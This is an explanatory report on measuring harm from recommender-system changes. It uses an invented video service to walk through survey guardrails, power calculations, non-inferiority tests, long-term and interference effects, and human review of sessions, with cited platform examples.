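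Meta has also responded directly to the survey evidence. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), company spokesman Andy Stone called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between user surveys and prevalence, and said that Meta acts on both. He also noted that the survey did not precisely define unwanted advances. According to Claims Journal (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition.

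Mosseri's objection somewhat weakens a single survey figure, but it matters less when two random groups answer the same question, because both should misremember events and misunderstand the question in much the same way. A stricter definition of unwanted advances would not obviously help, since only the recipient knows whether an advance was unwanted.

### Complaints, hides and opt-outs

User reports and "not interested" taps are easy to collect, and any user can submit them at any time. They can reveal a sudden problem, such as a wave of spam, within hours. But few people use them. According to Béjar's email, 1% of people who have a bad experience report it. At most of the workshop's platforms, only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts.

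Low reporting could explain why user reports stayed flat under policy B. The invented service runs a weekly survey that asks a random sample of users whether they had a bad experience on the service in the past seven days. Of those surveyed, 4.0% said yes under A and 4.4% under B. With a million users on each policy, those rates would mean 40,000 people under A and 44,000 under B. If 1% of them filed a report, the service would receive 400 reports under A and 440 under B, a difference that chance could easily produce.

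The design of a control also affects how often people use it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Meta document on Instagram's option to hide like counts. When people had to choose to hide the counts, 0.72% did, but when Instagram hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. The invented service therefore could not use hides to compare two policies if one version of the app had a more visible hide button.

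Some users report posts to silence an opponent or promote a cause. Platforms have responded by capping the effect of reports and giving less weight to users who misuse them. Even so, rare negative signals can improve ranking. Facebook built a model to predict when people would dismiss a post. Using it raised the "worth your time" survey score by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

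### Night-time viewing, heavy use and separate groups

Usage logs can give a warning without a survey. The invented service could count the people who watch between midnight and 5 a.m. on at least three nights a week, and those who watch for more than four hours a day. These counts cover every user and can rise sharply while the average hardly changes. They are weak evidence of harm on their own, because someone watching at 3 a.m. may be a nurse after a late shift or a parent feeding a baby. The service could learn more by asking a sample of these users its regret question.

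Heavy use also tends to rise with watch time. If everyone watched 2% more, someone who had been watching 3 hours 56 minutes would pass four hours. To allow for this, the service can compare the share of people above four hours under B with the share above about 3 hours 55 minutes under A. If B's share is clearly larger, heavy viewers have increased their viewing by more than 2%.

The service should also split its survey results by user group because, as with watch time, a small group could account for the whole average rise of 0.4 percentage points under B. Several platforms told the workshop that they often saw large differences by country, age or intensity of use, while others thought such differences were rare. Splitting the results is still worthwhile where one group is plainly more vulnerable. Cunningham and colleagues describe a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy"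 viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users.

The service should sort people into light and heavy users by how much they watched before the test. If it used viewing during the test, policy B could turn some moderate users into heavy ones, and the "heavy" groups under A and B would contain different kinds of people. Grouping people by age also requires care because ages may be missing. Instagram asked for age at the end of its survey and so had it for only 67.5% of respondents.

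Every extra split creates another chance of a false alarm. If the service makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. The service can choose a few groups in advance and use a stricter statistical test when it checks many. When Instagram's researchers compared the holdout with other users, they got the same results with and without a stricter test.

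### Who answers, and what happens to a popular score

Many people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose people with a bad experience are twice as likely to answer as everyone else. If 4.0% of one group and 4.4% of another had a bad experience, the survey results would be 7.7% and 8.4%. Both figures would be far too high, but they would still show that the second group was worse off.

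The comparison can mislead if the policy changes who answers. If unhappy users were about 10% more likely to respond under B than under A, and everyone else responded at the same rate, the survey would show a rise from 4.0% to 4.4% even though experiences had not changed. This would be hard to detect from overall response rates because so few users are unhappy. The service could send extra reminders to a random part of each sample and see whether the gap persists as more people answer. It should also sample from a list of users, because sampling from sessions would over-represent people who open the app often.

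Surveys yield too few answers to rank every item for every user, so companies train models to predict the answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using item surveys. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained roughly 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still help when applied across many views. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

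Quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it, can also benefit the company. Facebook removed many of its quality adjustments, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more content views, but after two years they were less active. Three weeks after YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, its watch time was down 0.5%, but it had recovered by three months. Platforms report that using survey answers can improve retention too, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

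Combining what people say they want with what they click remains difficult. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe building a news service that has sent personalised newsletters since January 2025. Readers rate their interest in 14 topics, and the system merges a ranking based on those ratings with one based on clicks. The researchers found no straightforward way to balance the two rankings and few standard measures of whether a ranking respects stated preferences. They still rely largely on inspecting the recommendations, and they do not find this entirely satisfactory.

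Once the optimiser targets a predicted survey score, that score becomes another proxy that can drift from what users want. Creators may learn which openings win good ratings, and the policy may favour items whose value to users the model overestimates. Staff can also weaken a survey through its wording. Several platforms tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers agreed with their existing quality scores. Such questions can help the platforms justify demoting unpopular material, but they are less likely to contradict the scores they were chosen to match.

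The invented service can reduce the risk by using one survey to rank content and another to judge launches. Ranking engineers should not train models on the second survey or choose its questions, and its wording should stay fixed during a test. A survey run by outsiders would be even harder for the company to adjust in its own favour. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports on one such panel.

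### Limits for policy B

A guardrail needs a number, and the service should set it before anyone sees the results. Suppose that it had agreed on these limits before the test of policy B:

| Measure | Counted over | Largest acceptable rise from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad experience in the past week | People surveyed | 0.2 percentage points |
| Would rather have skipped the video | Videos sampled | 0.5 percentage points |
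| Prevalence | Views sampled | 1 view in 10,000 |
| Watches after midnight at least three nights a week | All users in the test | 5% of A's figure |
| Watches more than four hours a day | All users in the test | 5% of A's figure |

The first limit also applies separately to users under 18 and to the 5% who watched most before the test. With 20 million daily users, a rise of 0.2 points would give about 40,000 more people a bad experience each week. Statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable, so someone has to weigh it against what users gain from the new policy. This is easier to do honestly before a popular project depends on the answer.

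Small increases in bad experiences can add up even when each change stays within its limit. If the service launched 20 changes in a year and each raised the rate of bad experiences by a permitted 0.2 percentage points, the rate would double from 4.0% to 8.0%. The service therefore also needs a yearly limit on the total increase, which it can check by comparing its users with a holdout group that received none of the changes.

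Decision-makers also have to see the figures. In a 2023 chat that he reviewed at the Meta trial, Instagram's director of product design complained that company lawyers had removed data on teenagers' exposure to suicide, self-injury and eating-disorder content from a presentation to executives, the Los Angeles Times reports. IBTimes UK's *Meta Under Fire After Whistleblower Claims* reports that Meta argued the states had taken their evidence out of context. The invented service can avoid such disputes by showing the guardrails beside watch time on the dashboard, so that nobody has to decide whether to include them.

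Finally, when the data are unclear, it is safer to launch a policy only if the survey can rule out a rise in bad experiences of more than 0.2 points. If the service instead blocked a policy only when the survey proved such a rise, almost any policy would pass a survey with few answers. Policy B fails the safer test because its measured rise of 0.4 points is twice the limit. At full scale, that rise would mean about 80,000 more people with a bad experience every week.

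## Making tests long and large enough to detect harm

The service could have missed policy B's rise in bad experiences, from 4.0% to 4.4% of the people surveyed. With only 5,000 answers on each policy, a true rise of that size would reach statistical significance in about one survey in six. In the other five, the data scientists would report no significant change, and the launch reviewers might take that to mean no harm. A test can also miss harm because it ends too soon or the harm reaches both groups of users.

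### How many people a test needs

Two random groups always differ a little by chance. Analysts usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The power of a test is its probability of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists, and the usual target is 80%. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, gives the standard formula for the number of people needed on each policy:

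n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

Here σ² is the variance of the measure and d is the smallest difference that the test should detect. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and the 0.84 to 80% power. Twice the square of their sum is 15.7, which a common rule of thumb rounds to 16. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs at rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), so:

n = 16 p(1 − p)/d²

For a rise from 4.0% to 4.4%, this gives 16 × 0.04 × 0.96/0.004², or 38,400 answers on each policy. If 5% of people respond, the service must invite 768,000 users on each policy. Its test, with a million users on each, is just large enough. Because the formula squares d, halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed.

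| Harm | Rate under A | Rise to detect | Needed on each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad experience in the past week | 4.0% | 0.4 points | 38,400 answers |
| Bad experience in the past week | 4.0% | 0.2 points | 153,600 answers |
| Watches past 3 a.m. every night for a week | 0.1% | 0.01 points | 1.6 million users |

The last row shows a rare harm that rises by a tenth, which would affect 2,000 more people across the whole service. Even with usage logs that cover everyone in the test, the service has too few users, and the test would probably miss the rise. With a million users on each policy, it could reliably detect only a rise of about an eighth or more.

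### Making the proposer show that harm is small

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant result is not evidence that two methods perform equally, because a test with too little power produces the same result.

The safer launch rule for policy B avoids this mistake by requiring survey data that rule out a rise in bad experiences of more than 0.2 percentage points. This is a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that B raises bad experiences by at least that much and requires the proposer to collect enough data to reject it. The data scientists calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, and B passes only if the whole interval lies below 0.2 percentage points.

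Suppose a survey with 5,000 answers on each policy found bad-experience rates of 4.0% and 4.1%. The interval for the difference would run from −0.67 to 0.87 points. An ordinary test would find no significant harm, but the data would be compatible with 174,000 more people having bad experiences each week, so the non-inferiority test would block the launch. If the actual figures of 4.0% and 4.4% came from 38,400 answers each, the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.68 points. B would fail again, because its proposers would not have shown that its true effect was within the limit, though it might be.

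With this protection, the service would need 153,600 answers on each policy for an 80% chance of passing B, even if B had no effect on bad experiences. At a 5% response rate, it would have to invite about three million people on each policy. The service could enlarge the test, which would expose more people to a policy that might harm them, or use reminders to push the response rate above 15%. Relaxing the limit to 0.4 points would reduce the number of answers needed, which is another reason to set the limit in advance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* also recommends basing the limit on something substantive rather than a round number.

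For small groups, even a perfect response rate may not be enough. Each policy has 50,000 heavy viewers, the 5% who watched most before the test. If all of them answered, the smallest rise the service could reliably rule out would be about 0.35 points. At a 5% response rate, it would be 1.6 points. Enforcing the service's 0.2-point limit for heavy viewers with this test would also block most harmless policies. To avoid that, the service would have to enrol more heavy viewers, accept a wider limit for them or depend more on the usage logs.

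Spotify uses non-inferiority tests in its release decisions. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe a rule with four conditions. At least one success metric must improve significantly, every guardrail metric must pass its non-inferiority test, no metric may get significantly worse, and checks on the experiment, such as whether the groups are the intended size, must find no problem.

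Each extra guardrail gives a harmless change another chance to fail. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten only 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable risk of a wrong rejection among the tests. The invented service has seven guardrail checks, including separate ones for teenagers and heavy viewers, plus a test for improvement. Keeping the total risk at 20% would limit each of the eight tests to 2.5%, which raises the 16 in the formula to about 31 and nearly doubles the number of people needed. Without that correction, harmless changes would be blocked so often that reviewers might start ignoring the guardrails.

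Guardrails that must all pass do not need the stricter significance threshold that analysts use when searching many metrics for an effect. Schultzberg explains that adding a guardrail can only make a launch harder, whereas adding a success metric raises the chance that a useless change will look good by luck.

### Effects that take months to develop

Policy B's two-week test was a typical length. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said experiments typically last between three days and three months. Companies care about results over quarters or years, so they extrapolate from shorter experiments.

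The workshop participants thought that extrapolating from short tests rarely gets the direction of a long-term effect wrong. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. But the participants listed changes to content quality among the exceptions, and those are the changes a service would worry about in a recommendation policy. Systematic public evidence is also scarce, and companies tend to stop very harmful tests early, so the long tests on record are not a fair sample. Even when short and long tests agree about retention, harm could take longer to appear, as it might if viewers slowly formed a habit of watching late into the night.

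An effect can grow over time even if its direction stays the same. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effect of a ranking change on daily social media use takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size along a smooth exponential curve, it will have reached only 28% of it when a two-week test ends. In a long experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of showing more advertisements could more than double between two months and one year.

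Google's search advertising group wanted to measure how users learn to ignore ads after seeing poor ones and become more willing to click after seeing good ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why a longer A/B test was not enough. The immediate effect of a change in advertising varied with the season and with other system updates, and even small variations could hide what users had learned.

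They therefore added a post-period. One group saw the changed advertising, usually for about three months, while another kept the old version. Both groups then saw identical advertising, so any remaining difference in clicking reflected what users had learned earlier. To track the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the changed version to a third group, drawn afresh each day from users who normally saw the old one. Each day, the first and third groups saw the same version, but only the first group had months of experience with it.

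Across ten changes to the amount and ranking of advertising, users' willingness to click shifted and then settled at a new level. The effects on smartphones were strong, and Google cut the amount of advertising on its mobile interface by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business. This is Google's own account, and the study tracked browser cookies rather than identified people. However, the researchers checked the method in several ways and think it unlikely that biases among long-lived cookies explain the results.

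The invented service could use the same design to look for habits. It could keep a group on policy B for three months, then move it back to policy A. If those users still watched after midnight more often than users who had been on A throughout, withdrawing B would not immediately undo its effect.

For services that cannot run such a design on every change, *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a less demanding method that Microsoft used on many experiments. It checks for user learning by tracking how the difference between the two groups changes during an ordinary test. Seasonal changes that affect one version more than the other can distort the result, though large errors of this kind are rare, according to the paper. The paper recommends the method mainly for identifying tests that need to run longer.

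Facebook's experiment with fewer notifications shows that running a test for longer can reverse its result. For more than a year, the company sent one group only the notifications it judged relevant. According to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite Meta's 2022 account, this group at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year it was spending more. A team that judged the change by time spent in the first weeks would have rejected it. The result is about time spent, so it doesn't establish that people were better off with fewer notifications.

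Teams can also keep some users on the old policy after launch, as a holdout. For the invented service, a holdout of 400,000 people, or 2% of its users, would be enough to detect a rise of 0.4 points in bad experiences from a whole year's changes. This assumes that 5% of them would answer the survey and that the service would survey many more people outside the holdout. Engineers would have to keep the old policy working all year, and the people in the holdout would miss any improvements. If bad experiences rose, the service would know that the year's changes together had caused harm, but it would need further tests to find out which ones were responsible.

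### Short-run stand-ins for long-run results

Few teams can wait a year for every decision, so companies look for surrogates, short-run measures that predict a long-run result. The simplest surrogate for daily use in six months is daily use this week. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that more elaborate surrogates often do no better, and that decision-makers distrust a complicated score when nobody can explain why it changed.

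A measure can predict an outcome without affecting it. For example, people with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to be watching next year, so watch time would predict retention even if raising it didn't make anyone stay. When researchers compared estimates from ordinary usage data with the results of a 21-month experiment at Pandora, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

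Surrogates based on past experiments avoid that problem, but chance differences between groups can bias them. If chance puts a few extra enthusiastic users in one group, that group will have higher watch time in the first week and higher retention months later. Across many small tests, the two measures will be correlated even if none of the changes had any effect. Analysts can reduce this error by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then taking the short-run result from one half and the long-run result from the other. They still need many long experiments, which few companies have.

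A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team optimizes for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between engagement at seven days and engagement at 60 days, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The seven-day figure improves, but the company has given people no new reason to stay.

Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, has published an unusually detailed search for surrogates. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been active on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. The researchers looked for actions on the day between the two periods that predicted this change.

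Which behaviors predicted a lasting increase in use depended on how they measured activity. When they compared each person's activity with that person's own history, clicks on images and light engagement with many topics predicted an increase. When they divided the count of each action by the number of images the person had been shown and subtracted the person's usual rate, both predicted a lasting decrease, as did two other measures of variety. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted an increase under both methods.

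The sign can change because clicks can rise while the click rate falls. For example, someone who normally sees 100 images and clicks on ten might see 300 one day and click on 18, which raises clicks by 80% but lowers the rate from 10% to 6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the raw counts mainly captured broad but shallow browsing. That is plausible, but dividing by images seen could also produce some of the reversal by itself. If people who will soon return more often also browse more now, their clicks per image may fall without the clicks doing any harm. The analysis is observational, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

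The same check would be useful for policy B. If likes rose by 1% while people watched 2% more videos, likes per video fell by about 1%, so the increase in likes on the dashboard would be poor evidence that people preferred what they saw.

Pinterest measured sustained engagement, not welfare, so someone who started opening the app compulsively would count as a success. The researchers treat longer sessions as a good sign because people return sooner after them, but in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can come from content that is merely harder to stop consuming. A surrogate that predicts retention perfectly could still be useless for detecting regret. To find a surrogate for harm, a service would need to run long experiments that measure harm at the end.

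One of Pinterest's live tests also shows why tests need to run long and examine subgroups. The company began to penalise images that people opened for less than a second, treating them as disappointing recommendations. Overall home feed results improved, but longer measurement found declining engagement and retention among less committed users. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the time limit, because these users decided faster whether an image was worth pursuing. A month-long test with a half-second limit for these users found positive trends in daily and weekly use among both less and more committed users.

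### Harm that reaches both groups

Hostility between users, like creators' worse videos, can reach both groups in a test, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. Suppose a full launch would raise bad experiences from 4.0% to 5.0%, with 0.4 points of the rise coming from the videos that B recommends to each person and 0.6 from other users, whom B has made more hostile in the comments. If only 5% of users are on B during the test, and the second effect grows in proportion to that share, it adds just 0.03 points, and it adds them to both groups because everyone reads the same comments. The test would therefore measure a difference of 0.4 points instead of the full 1.0.

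Statisticians call it interference when a treatment given to some people affects others. Several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, but Cunningham and colleagues note that these experiments measured effects only on the viewers, not on the people who make the content or on other users. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that Google's tests similarly could not capture how advertisers and publishers responded.

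Randomly assigning whole communities can capture some of these effects. If people who mostly watch and comment on each other's videos all get the same policy, the hostility that B causes will stay largely within the B communities. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) cites an Airbnb pricing experiment in which this kind of design reduced the bias from interference.

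A test that assigns whole communities to a policy needs more people, because members of a community resemble one another and each extra answer adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers from each community and r is the correlation between them. With 100 answers per community and a correlation of only 0.01, the service would need about 76,400 answers on each policy instead of 38,400. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns that companies still seem to plan such tests with the standard formulas, which leaves the tests with too little power.

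A service can also run a switchback test, which switches everyone back and forth between two policies, for example every few hours, and compares the periods. This suits effects that appear and disappear quickly, such as a shortage of drivers in a ride-hailing service. It would work poorly for sleep or habits, because the effects of one policy would continue into periods when the other is running.

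More careful analysis can help too, if the analyst knows how harm spreads. Kim and colleagues simulated a ride-hailing company that pays bonuses to attract drivers to some zones, which can draw them away from neighbouring ones. The company had to choose where to pay bonuses while keeping any loss of service within a limit in the zones where passengers already waited longest. In the scenario where only those zones lost service, a rule that used the best estimates without allowing for error broke the limit in 16% of its choices. A rule that allowed for both chance and bias broke it in 0.06%, but made no change in about a quarter of the simulations. The second rule can still fail to protect those zones if the analyst overlooks a way that a change in one zone affects another. A video service knows much less about how hostility spreads between its users than the simulated company knew about its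 zones.

Effects on creators are harder to test, because creators adapt to a policy only when it controls enough of their audience. The service could launch policy B throughout one country for several months and watch how new videos there change. That would expose everyone in the country to any harm, and with only a few countries to compare, the service might mistake the effect of an election or a school holiday for that of the policy. Creators with audiences abroad would still respond partly to policy A.

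Interference can also come from the software. Policies A and B might use the same model to predict which videos people will finish. If B recommends more videos of street quarrels, the model gets more data about who finishes them, and its predictions change for users on A too. The difference between the groups may then understate B's effect. Sigerson and colleagues point out that such a model keeps changing during a long test even if no engineer modifies it.

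The service could train a separate model for each policy, using only data from that policy's users. But B's model would then learn from one million people during the test and 20 million after launch, so the test would not represent the policy that users eventually got. The service could at least make the comparison fair by training a model for A on one million users too. It would have to pay for that extra model, and both groups would get worse recommendations than a model trained on the full data could provide.

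## Having people examine what the policy recommends

More people reported a bad experience under policy B than under A, but a percentage doesn't show what B recommended to them, so someone has to look at the feeds. Reviewers work slowly and see only a few users' sessions, so they are better at identifying the kind of harm than at counting how many people it affects.

### Judging a session as a sequence

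A feed can do harm even if every item in it is acceptable, so reviewers need to judge whole sessions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that safety depends on what users see, how often and in what order.

Suppose 10% of views under both policy A and policy B go to videos that idealise thin bodies, none of which breaks a rule. Under A, these videos are scattered at random, so only about one 20-video session in 2,400 contains eight or more. Under B, a quarter of sessions contain exactly eight and the rest contain none. A reviewer who samples single views will find 10% under either policy, and the prevalence of rule-breaking videos will be zero under both. Only a reviewer who reads whole sessions will easily see the difference. Order and timing can also matter, since watching videos about a workout, then a strict diet, then a three-day fast in one evening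 is different from watching the same three over a month.

Since 2023, YouTube has limited how often it recommends certain videos to teenagers that may be fine alone but could become a problem when repeated, according to its *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*. The limits cover six categories, including videos that idealise particular body weights, show intimidation or give bad financial advice. YouTube does not say there how much repetition fell.

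Automatic rules against repetition can miss it when they compare too few items at a time. *SR-Agent* (2026) describes a shopping session with five very similar pairs of trousers at positions 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The shop's rules checked only two positions at a time, and unrelated products separated the trousers, so the rules never took effect. A model that reviewed the whole session detected the repetition.

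### A review sheet for policy B

The invented service's usage logs show that almost all of B's extra viewing came from 5% of its users, who each watched about 20 more minutes a day. A simple random sample of 400 people on B would include only about 20 of them. The service therefore draws 200 users from this group and 200 from everyone else on B. It pairs each of them with a user on A whose age and viewing before the test were similar. It then picks one session at random from each person.

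By the sample-size formula used for the survey, 200 sessions per group are about enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in the share with a problem. If two reviewers spend half an hour each on all 800 sessions, the work takes 800 hours, or a week for 20 people. They watch the videos in order, without knowing which policy chose them, and fill in a sheet like this one:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
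| What did this person seem to want at the start? | A sentence, or "can't tell" |
| What is the most repeated theme, and how many videos share it? | Theme and count |
| Do the videos become more extreme, hostile or bleak? | Yes or no, and where it begins |
| Did the person skip videos or tap "not interested" and then get more of the same? | Yes or no, with positions |
| Does any single video appear to break the rules? | Yes or no, with positions |
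| Would a session like this every day be a problem for someone of this age? | Yes or no, with a reason |
| How sure are you? | Low, medium or high |

The analysts have to correct for the uneven sampling before they report an overall rate. If reviewers found a problem in 20% of sessions from the 5% group and 4% of sessions from the rest, pooling the two samples would give 12%. The estimate for a typical user on B is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4%, or 4.8%. The service chose the 5% group because its viewing had risen, and some of those people would have watched more under A anyway. A difference between them and their partners on A therefore gives the analysts something to test further, but does not prove that B's choice of videos kept them watching.

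Reviewers should record their answers separately before they discuss them, so that the service can measure how often they agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) had pairs of native speakers label 300 videos from France, Italy and Sweden as harmful or not. The pairs agreed on 80.3%. Given how often they used each label, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so kappa was 0.54, which researchers conventionally call moderate. Raw agreement overstates reliability especially when problems are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 2% of sessions, and never the same ones, still agree on 96%.

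A viewing session can reveal an illness, a religion or a sexual orientation. Reviewers need to see the videos, the skips and the viewer's age band, but not a name, a location or exact times, and the service should leave out private uploads. Removing names is not always enough, since a person who watches every match played by one school's hockey team may be easy to recognise. For data that could identify someone, Mozilla's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* suggests that outside researchers work in "clean rooms", monitored environments from which nothing leaves without a privacy check. In-house reviewers should work under the same restriction.

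### Comparing two feeds without labels

For a side-by-side review, the service computes the first 20 videos that each policy would offer when a sampled user opens the app, and shows the user only one of the lists. Later, a reviewer sees both lists and a short summary of the user's interests. Software randomly places the lists on the left and right and hides which policy made each. The reviewer answers "Which list would you rather this person got?" and "Which is more repetitive?", and can call a tie on either question. If reviewers prefer one policy's list in 115 of 200 pairs, not counting ties, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time.

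In some pairs, both lists should come from the same policy. A reviewer who keeps preferring the left-hand list in those pairs is responding to its position. The service should also give some pairs to two reviewers and calculate kappa, as it does for sessions.

The comparison covers only the opening of a session. Once the user starts watching and skipping, each policy would adapt differently, and nobody knows how the user would have reacted to the list they never saw. A policy that gradually narrows a feed could therefore look harmless. Side-by-side review does have a privacy advantage if users judge their own pairs, because no stranger has to see their interests. Participants in the audit by Milli and colleagues, for example, judged their own tweets.

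### Test accounts

Staff can create accounts that imitate particular kinds of user, which avoids using a real person's history. Facebook did this in 2019 with "Carol Smith", a fictional 41-year-old conservative mother. The account followed verified pages such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Within one day, page recommendations "had already devolved toward polarizing content", according to the internal study quoted in VICE's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*. KTVZ's *The big takeaways from the Facebook Papers*, which dates the study to June, reports that after two days Facebook recommended a page about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers.

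CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* describes two other accounts that Facebook researchers ran that year. One, an American liberal named "Karen Jones", began to see memes mocking the Republican senator Mitch McConnell. The other, a test user in India, received violent images connected with border clashes with Pakistan. A Facebook spokesperson told CBS News that the conservative account was "a perfect example" of research the company does to improve its systems, and that it had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon.

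All three accounts engaged only with what Facebook recommended. They are good evidence that the policy could lead a user to such material quickly, but not of how many real users it led there, because most people ignore most recommendations.

Saffari and Pierri ran a larger test with a very different script. They used three accounts for each of four ages in each of three countries, and the software scrolled on after a second or less. When the accounts searched for words such as "casino" or "blood", a model classed 35–56% of the results as harmful, but the recommended feed changed little afterwards. The two tests covered different services in different years, Facebook in 2019 and TikTok in 2026, so the contrast proves little about either company. But even on the same service, an account that follows every recommendation would probably be shown a different feed from one that scrolls quickly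 past everything.

The invented service should therefore give each imaginary user several scripts. In one, the user might watch every video to the end. In another, they might linger only on dieting videos, and in a third, they might start with dieting videos and then try to stop seeing them by tapping "not interested". Analysts should run each script on several accounts under each policy. Because each recommendation depends on earlier ones, they should measure variation between accounts and not treat hundreds of videos from one account as independent evidence. Reviewers can judge the sessions with the same sheet and the same measure of agreement.

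Reviewers also need to check which kinds of content make up a headline rate. In the TikTok audit, the highest rate for scrolling alone was 48.6%, for Italian accounts with a stated age of 19. Of that, 45.9 percentage points came from categories, such as sexually suggestive videos, that TikTok restricts for minors but permits for adults, including 19-year-olds.

Replaying real people's viewing histories makes test accounts more lifelike. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used the YouTube viewing of American adults recorded by Nielsen, a media-measurement company. Automated accounts watched the same videos in the same order, and software saved the top 30 recommendations after each video. Someone still has to store the original histories securely, and a replay can't show what the person would have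 chosen from a different feed. Mozilla points out that outsiders who create such accounts risk legal action from platforms. The service's own staff don't face that risk, but they must keep the accounts' activity out of the policy's training data.

### Paid raters

Large companies also pay people to judge recommendations against written guidelines. According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, outside evaluators rate search results, recommendations and the relevance of certain videos, and the company uses their feedback to evaluate and train its systems. The evaluators follow Google's search guidelines, and Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) require raters to represent people in their own locale. Other reviewers enforce YouTube's rules and remove videos.

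Raters can influence how far a video spreads. In 2019, each video that YouTube sent for evaluation received up to nine opinions, and doctors advised on videos about medical treatments, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. YouTube used the consensus to train models that find borderline videos and limit their spread. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that evaluators were asked, among other things, whether content promoted unsubstantiated conspiracy theories. A service that works this way should keep the individual votes, because a 5–4 vote and a 9–0 vote can produce the same consensus.

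Raters answer the question in their instructions, which may not be the question that matters. BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Has A Massive Child Exploitation Problem* (2017) draws on interviews with ten current and former YouTube raters and reports that raters described their guidelines as confusing and inadequate. According to Engadget's *YouTube's poor AI training led to rise of child exploitation videos* (2017), YouTube usually instructed them to give high ratings mainly for production values, so a disturbing but carefully made video could score well.

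The limits of the raters' job were also unclear. YouTube said that search raters do not decide whether a video breaks its rules. Raw Story's *YouTube contractors explain how the company's 'inadequate' guidelines lead to promotion* (2017) reports that, in the same week, YouTube asked raters whether videos were suitable for children aged nine to 12 to watch alone on YouTube Kids. YouTube's statement may have been accurate, since suitability for children is a different question from whether a video breaks the rules, but these raters were judging safety.

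The invented service could sample sessions for its raters separately for each large language and age group, and send each session to at least two raters from the right region. It should pay raters by the hour, since paying per session rewards skimming. Contractors are another group of strangers who see what users watch, so their privacy limits should be at least as strict as those for employees.

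### Affected users and specialists

A reviewer can see that someone watched videos of quarrels until 3 a.m. but not whether that person enjoyed them, so the service could also interview users. It could invite people from the 5% group, people who wished they had skipped a video and people who had stopped using the app. With the person's consent, the interviewer would open one of their recent sessions and ask what they had wanted when they started, where they would have liked to stop and what kept them from stopping. Two researchers can then sort the answers into themes independently and compare the results. Interviewing a child requires consent from both the child and a parent, and some children will say less if the parent is in the room.

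Choosing interviewees entirely at random would waste most of the effort. A random sample of 20 users has an 88% chance of including someone with a problem that affects one in ten people, but only an 18% chance if the problem affects one in 100. Harmful exposure can be concentrated among a small share of users. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median American Facebook user saw, but warns that people drawn to fringe content form tight clusters, which observers can easily miss.

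Clinicians are most useful before the review begins, because they can say which patterns to look for. YouTube chose its six repetition categories with an advisory committee that includes people from clinical backgrounds. At the invented service, clinicians could also read the sessions on which reviewers disagreed, plus a random set that both reviewers had passed. They would need the random set to find dangers that ordinary reviewers don't recognise. They should judge the feed, not try to diagnose the person who watched it.

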